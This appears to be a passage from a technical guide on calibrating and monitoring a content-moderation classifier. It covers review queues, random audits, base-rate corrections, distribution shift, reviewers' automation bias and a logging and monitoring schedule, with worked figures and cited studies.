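People supplied the labels in all six studies, and two recruited people specifically to do this. But no one in any of the studies received a case because the software had just passed it on. The results therefore show which cases a rule selects, but they are weaker evidence of what reviewers would do with those cases.

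The coders in Texas took a median of 7.4 seconds per judgment, but most of their questions had an obvious answer of no. A review queue leaves out the obvious cases, so a manager who planned staffing at 7.4 seconds per case would probably hire too few people. Two coders in Texas gave the same answer 99% of the time, again mostly on obvious cases, while Koomullil's three readers all agreed on 77% of a sample with many more doubtful ones. Moderators working through a review band will probably agree at a rate closer to 77%.

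## Running the review queue and noticing when it fails

The site uses its fitted curve to accept the 800 messages in group A unread and send the other 200 to moderators. It can count the 24 violations left up in group A only because moderators once labelled all 1,000 messages. Next month the number could be 24 or 240, and the moderators might not notice the difference because they no longer read group A.

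### Confident mistakes

The review band sends doubtful messages to moderators, but if the classifier gives a violation a probability of 0.01, the software accepts the message and no moderator sees it.

Careful readers disagree about an ambiguous text, such as an insult between friends that may be a joke. An unfamiliar text contains something that the training texts lacked, such as new slang or a deliberate misspelling. A probability near 0.5 is right for an ambiguous text and sends it to a person, but an unfamiliar text can get any probability. Kivlichan and colleagues explain that more training data reduces uncertainty about unfamiliar texts but not about ambiguous ones. They also warn that a classifier may learn to rely on particular words or a dialect, and then be confidently wrong about reclaimed slurs or replies that argue against abuse. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) lists "Don't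 judge it by bad cover picture" among the texts that its classifier confidently labelled as negative, probably because of the word "bad".

Disagreement among several classifiers might reveal unfamiliar texts, but the evidence for this is weak. Kivlichan and colleagues tested BERT models trained on Wikipedia comments on news comments, which differed from the training data, and found that an average of ten models picked out errors slightly less well than a single model (0.348 against 0.358, where 1 is perfect). A detector built for the purpose may do better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that, in a test with toxic comments, such a detector removed 60% of the texts from an unfamiliar source, while other methods of withholding uncertain answers left a high error rate.

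Many of Jev's errors on the Texas crash reports lay outside the uncertain range. Reports with a mechanical defect that Jev missed made up about 1.8% of the total, but Rafe and Das found that only 0.91% of reports had a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 on that question. Reading all of those would have recovered about half of the missed defects at best. Choosing a different threshold didn't help, but Claude Fable 5.1, given the same reports and instructions, reached an F1 of 0.99 on mechanical defects, against 0.69 for Jev. An operator can run a second model on a sample of accepted messages and have people read those on which the two models disagree, though this won't find mistakes that both models make.

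### Auditing the automatic decisions

A random audit can catch classifier mistakes that the operator didn't anticipate. The operator picks some automatic decisions at random and has a person judge each message without seeing the software's decision. Acceptances and removals need separate audits because their errors have different consequences.

If a share q of the accepted messages are violations, a random sample of n contains none with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.01 and n = 300, that is just under 5%. So if an audit finds no violations in 300 randomly sampled messages, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3/n. A site that accepts 800,000 messages a month could still pass this audit and leave almost 8,000 violations up.

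In group A, an audit of 300 would find about nine violations (3%), with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 5.6%. That is enough to rule out a very high violation rate, but not to tell whether the group belongs above or below the 4% threshold. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports a similar rate on a live platform, the social network Bluesky, where two of its authors judged 2.7% of randomly drawn posts unsafe.

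People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If an auditor misses 30% of violations, finding none in 300 messages puts the true rate below 1.4% rather than below 1%.

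Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that the effect comes mainly from a stricter standard for saying "yes", not from a poorer ability to tell targets from other things. Feedback seems to matter, because observers who learn after each case that "no" was right again become more reluctant to say "yes". In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead widen the category as real examples become rare. These experiments mostly used images, so an operator can't assume which way text auditors will err.

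The operator can measure both errors by mixing in messages whose correct label is known. If an auditor catches 40 of 50 planted violations, the miss rate is about 20%, and the operator can divide the audit's upper limit by 0.8 to account for it. Planted cases are less certain to reduce misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. For an important audit, a second reader is probably the better choice.

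### When violations become more common

Suppose violations rise from 13.6% of messages to 30%, and only the mix has changed, so violations and harmless messages each keep their old distribution of scores. Elkan's conversion then applies. With b for the old base rate and b′ for the new one, the corrected probability p′ follows from

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

For the site, the last factor is 0.429/0.157 = 2.72. On a Platt curve fitted to logits, the site can multiply the odds by 2.72 just by subtracting 1.00 from B.

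| Group | Before the change | After the correction | Old action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.036 | 0.092 | Accept | Review |
| B | 0.322 | 0.564 | Review | Review |
| C | 0.859 | 0.943 | Review | Remove |

Accepting a message in group A now costs 50 × 0.092 = 4.6 on average, compared with 2 for a review. The old actions would cost about 3,280 per thousand messages and the new ones about 1,950, but the new ones require 846 reviews per thousand. If the site can't review that many, its moderators should read group B first and then as much of A as they can.

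The site can detect this change before it has any new labels, because the share of traffic in each group would shift. Group A would fall from 80% to 68%, group B would rise from 12% to 16%, and group C would rise from 8% to 15%. On a day with 1,000 messages, the rise in C is more than eight standard errors.

The shares also partly test the assumption. The formula for estimating a total from flagged messages, applied to C's new share alone, gives a base rate of 30%, which implies that B's share should be 16%. If B's share is still 12%, no single base rate explains both figures, and something other than the mix has changed. A match supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, so the site should still label a random sample before relying on the correction for long.

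### When the texts themselves change

Suppose violations rise to 30% because of a spam campaign instead. The classifier doesn't recognise the campaign's wording and gives every message in it a score of 0.05. For each 1,000 ordinary messages, the campaign adds about 234 violations to group A. A quarter of that group are now violations, but its share of traffic has grown from 80% to 84%, so anyone watching only the scores would think the site had become safer.

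The base-rate correction doesn't fix this. Even if the site knew the base rate was 30%, the correction would put group A at 0.092 when the true share is 25%. It would also raise the probabilities in B and C, where nothing has changed. The site can learn what the new messages' scores mean only from labels on those messages.

Detectors of machine-written text face this problem whenever someone releases a new language model. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, treat human writing as fairly stable and machine writing as a family of distributions that keeps growing. They trained on text from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, then tested on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and paraphrased text. Their combination of three detectors was right 94.2% of the time. One used word choice and sentence structure, because different kinds of evidence may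 fail on different texts. Combining them could delay a failure, but each new language model still requires a fresh sample of labelled texts.

### Labels that come only from the queue

Refitting the curve to moderators' daily decisions can give wrong probabilities for messages they don't review. On the site, moderators label only groups B and C. A Platt curve fitted to 48 violations in 120 messages for B and 64 in 80 for C matches both groups exactly, but it gives group A a probability of 0.10, when the true share is 0.03. The site would then start sending all 800 group A messages to moderators, based on an estimate for which it had no evidence.

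If only the score determines which messages go to review, the labels are still representative of messages with scores inside the review band, but the fitted curve is wrong outside it. User reports make the problem worse. Suppose users report 20 messages from group A with a score of 0.05, and 12 are violations. A curve fitted to the reviewed messages will then map a score of 0.05 to a 60% chance of a violation.

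Real queues can differ greatly from the traffic they come from. On Bluesky, 2.7% of random posts were unsafe, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that 83.7% of the posts that moderation had acted on were unsafe. Moderators also leave many violations up. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimated that Reddit's moderators removed one in twenty comments that broke widely shared norms in 2016, and one in ten in 2020, so a dataset that labels every remaining comment as harmless would mislabel at least nine tenths of the violations.

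The site can fix this by giving every message a known, nonzero chance of being labeled and weighting each label by one divided by that chance. The site already reviews all of B and C, so those labels have a weight of 1. If it also draws one in eight messages from group A, it labels 100 of them and finds about three violations, each with a weight of 8. The estimated total is then 3 × 8 + 48 + 64 = 136 violations, which is correct.

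The extra labels have a net cost of only 50, because the reviews cost 200 and catching three violations saves 150. The estimates from one sample are imprecise, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points for group A, so the site has to combine many such samples.

The software must log each case's chance of selection when it makes the draw. Rafe and Das did this for the reports that Jev coded, because nobody could have reconstructed the chances later. For the smaller sample given to human coders, they picked reports one after another and then excluded some that might contain personal details. This left them with no selection probabilities to record, so they had to weight the labels to match known counts instead. A simple random draw within each score range avoids that work.

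### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

We have assumed so far that the moderators' labels are correct. Moderators' errors narrow the band, as the cost formulas showed, and the software causes some of them.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, with five people on each excerpt. Without seeing suggestions, a majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people saw the suggestions first, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them. The annotators were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions about vaccines on data, rose from 4 to 19.

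This also makes the model look better than it is. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. The same thing could happen to a calibration curve. If moderators see the stated 0.95 in the site's group C and accept it for half of the 16 harmless messages, the observed share rises from 80% to 90%. The refitted curve would then put the group near the removal threshold, partly because the stated probability had influenced the labels used to check it.

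Experts follow advice too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI prediction. The average error fell. But when the estimates were judged as above or below 25%, a cutoff used for DNA sequencing, 38 of the 560 judgments changed from right to wrong after wrong advice, and only 29 changed from wrong to right after correct advice. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since the experts never repeated the task without AI. Still, advice can improve estimates on average while making decisions at a threshold worse.

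Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts didn't abandon more correct judgments under time pressure, but the weight they gave to the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48. When they followed wrong advice, their average error was 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it.

Hiding the model's answer also has a drawback, since reviewers may flag fewer errors. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of AI-generated video advertisements. Reviewers who saw an AI judge's findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who couldn't see the findings marked 26% on average. One of the two reviewed the same advertisements both ways, and marked 57% with the findings and 19% without.

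It is unclear which figure is closer to the truth, because nobody had labelled those scenes independently. On other scenes with independent labels, only 46% of the judge's flags were right, which suggests that reviewers accepted too many. But people working without the findings clearly missed things. Without them, the reviewer who worked both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first third of the advertisements and 12% in the last third, as the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The same reviewer's rate didn't fall when the findings were visible.

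A sensible compromise is to ask for the moderator's decision, then show the software's answer and allow a change, logging both decisions. The first decision is the label for calibration, and the final one determines what happens to the message. This takes longer than a single decision, so a busy site could do it for a random share of the queue and refit the curve using only those labels and blind audits.

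The interface can also bias reviewers toward one answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct figure for each one they rejected. Similarly, if reviewers must write a reason to remove a message but can accept it with a click, they will probably accept too many.

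Reviewers in this experiment caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the task's written rules. That is a poor sign for moderation, which mostly involves applying rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers had no clear effect, while people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. These effects are unlikely to be the same everywhere, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that excessive reliance on automated answers appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Each site therefore has to measure the effects on its own reviewers by comparing their decisions on similar messages with the probability shown and hidden.

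### When reviewers split

Moderators will disagree about some borderline messages, as the readers of the grant texts did, and how much they disagree depends on the question. The advertisement reviewers agreed well on whether the product was wrong (0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). They agreed poorly on the script (0.26) and the placement of captions (0.11), even though they could see the AI judge's findings for all three questions.

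When moderators disagree, the calibrated probability depends on whose decision counts as the label. Suppose each moderator has a 10% chance of calling a message a violation. If one moderator supplies the label, the right probability is 0.10, which is inside the site's band. If the label is the majority vote of five moderators judging independently, the right probability is 0.009, and the software should accept the message. For a message that each moderator has a 60% chance of calling a violation, the majority has a 68% chance of doing so.

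The site therefore has to choose between majority votes and single decisions before it fits the curve, and use the same procedure when it tests the curve. Majority votes make sense if a panel would settle appeals, and single decisions make sense if one moderator's decision is final. If the site switches from one to the other, its probabilities will seem to lose their calibration even though the texts and the classifier haven't changed.

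High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are good. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. The annotators agreed more because their choices had moved towards the model's.

### Errors that cancel between groups

A probability can be right on average for a group of messages but wrong for every message in it. Suppose the site has corrected group A's probability to 0.03, which matches the group's 24 violations in 800 messages, and that these messages are in two languages.

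| Messages in group A | Number | Violations | Observed share | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main language | 600 | 6 | 1% | 0.03 |
| Second language | 200 | 18 | 9% | 0.03 |
| Both | 800 | 24 | 3% | 0.03 |

The group's point lies exactly on the diagonal of the reliability diagram, and its ECE is zero. The site accepts all 800 messages at a cost of 1,200. Reviewing only those in the second language would reduce the cost to 700, with 400 for reviews and 300 for the six remaining violations. Speakers of the second language also see nine times as many violations among their accepted messages, which the cost figures don't show.

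The crash reports provide a real example of an average hiding differences like these. The coders agreed with 59% of Jev's flags that were missing from the official record, but the rate was 77% on questions that Jev generally answered well and 24% on those it answered poorly.

The site needs to sample deliberately to look for such differences. A random audit of 100 messages from group A would include about 25 in the second language and two violations, too few to learn anything. The site should instead draw a fixed number from each language and weight the results appropriately. It can do the same for topics, and for new and established authors. Once a group has about 20 labelled violations, the site can fit a separate intercept for that group while keeping the same slope for all groups.

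Small groups can produce false alarms, however. If the site checks 20 groups at the usual 5% level, on average one will look miscalibrated by chance. A fresh sample from that group will usually show whether the miscalibration is real.

### A monitoring routine

For each message, the log should contain:

- the raw score at full precision, the corrected probability, and the versions of the classifier, prompt, policy and curve
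- the thresholds, the action, and the reason for any review (the band, an audit or a user report)
- the chance that the message had of getting a label
- the reviewer, the time taken, the decision, and whether the reviewer had seen the probability
- the language, the topic, the age of the author's account, and the result of any appeal

Rafe and Das also saved the version name that the service returned with each answer, to detect unannounced model changes. When they reworded one question to stop police chases from counting as aggressive driving, they ran 2,000 reports through both versions. Among the 13 reports that mentioned a chase, the average probability fell from 0.395 to 0.160, while the probabilities for the other questions hardly changed. A site can keep a similar fixed set of messages and score it again whenever the provider, prompt or policy changes. If the scores change, the curve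 needs refitting before the new version goes live.

The schedule below would suit a site that receives about 1,000 messages a day and audits one in eight of its automatic acceptances. The limits are rough judgements.

| When | What to check | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Share of messages in each score range | A change of more than three standard errors |
| Weekly | Violations found in the audit; planted cases missed | 40 or more violations in 700 messages; a clear rise in misses |
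| Monthly | Weighted Brier score and cross-entropy, skill score, slope and intercept | A calibration test figure above 6, or a clear fall in skill |
| Quarterly | The same figures by language, topic and author; blind second readings | A group on the wrong side of a threshold, confirmed by a second sample |

The weekly limit is based on the Platt curve, which predicts about 25 violations in 700 audited messages from group A. If the curve is right, 40 or more violations would occur by chance in well under 1% of weeks. If the share of violations rose to 7.8%, as it would with a base rate of 30%, the audit would find about 55. A rise from 3% to 4% is enough to change the decision for the whole group, but it would take about a month of audits to detect.

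The monthly test uses the same statistic as the procedure for choosing a correction, which is twice the total drop in cross-entropy. With weighted labels, the total drop is the drop in weighted average cross-entropy multiplied by the effective number of labels, which here is about half the actual number.

The Brier score should be read alongside the skill score. When Kivlichan and colleagues moved their classifier to news comments, the Brier score improved, but their figures imply that the skill score fell from about 37% to roughly zero.

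The next step depends on which check failed. If one new base rate can explain the shift in score shares, the site can apply the odds correction that day and confirm it with the next audit. If the shares have shifted in some other way, or the audit finds too many violations with normal-looking scores, the site should send more messages to people immediately, before it knows the cause. Lowering the bottom threshold catches only violations that scored just below the old one. Raising the audit rate from one in eight to one in two, across all accepted messages, also catches some violations scored at 0.01 and produces the labels needed for a new curve.

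The site should refit the curve once it has about 40 violations from after the change, leaving out the older labels if the texts are different. If skill stays low after refitting, the classifier can no longer separate violations from harmless messages well enough, and the site should retrain or replace it. Until then, the site should keep the higher audit rate.
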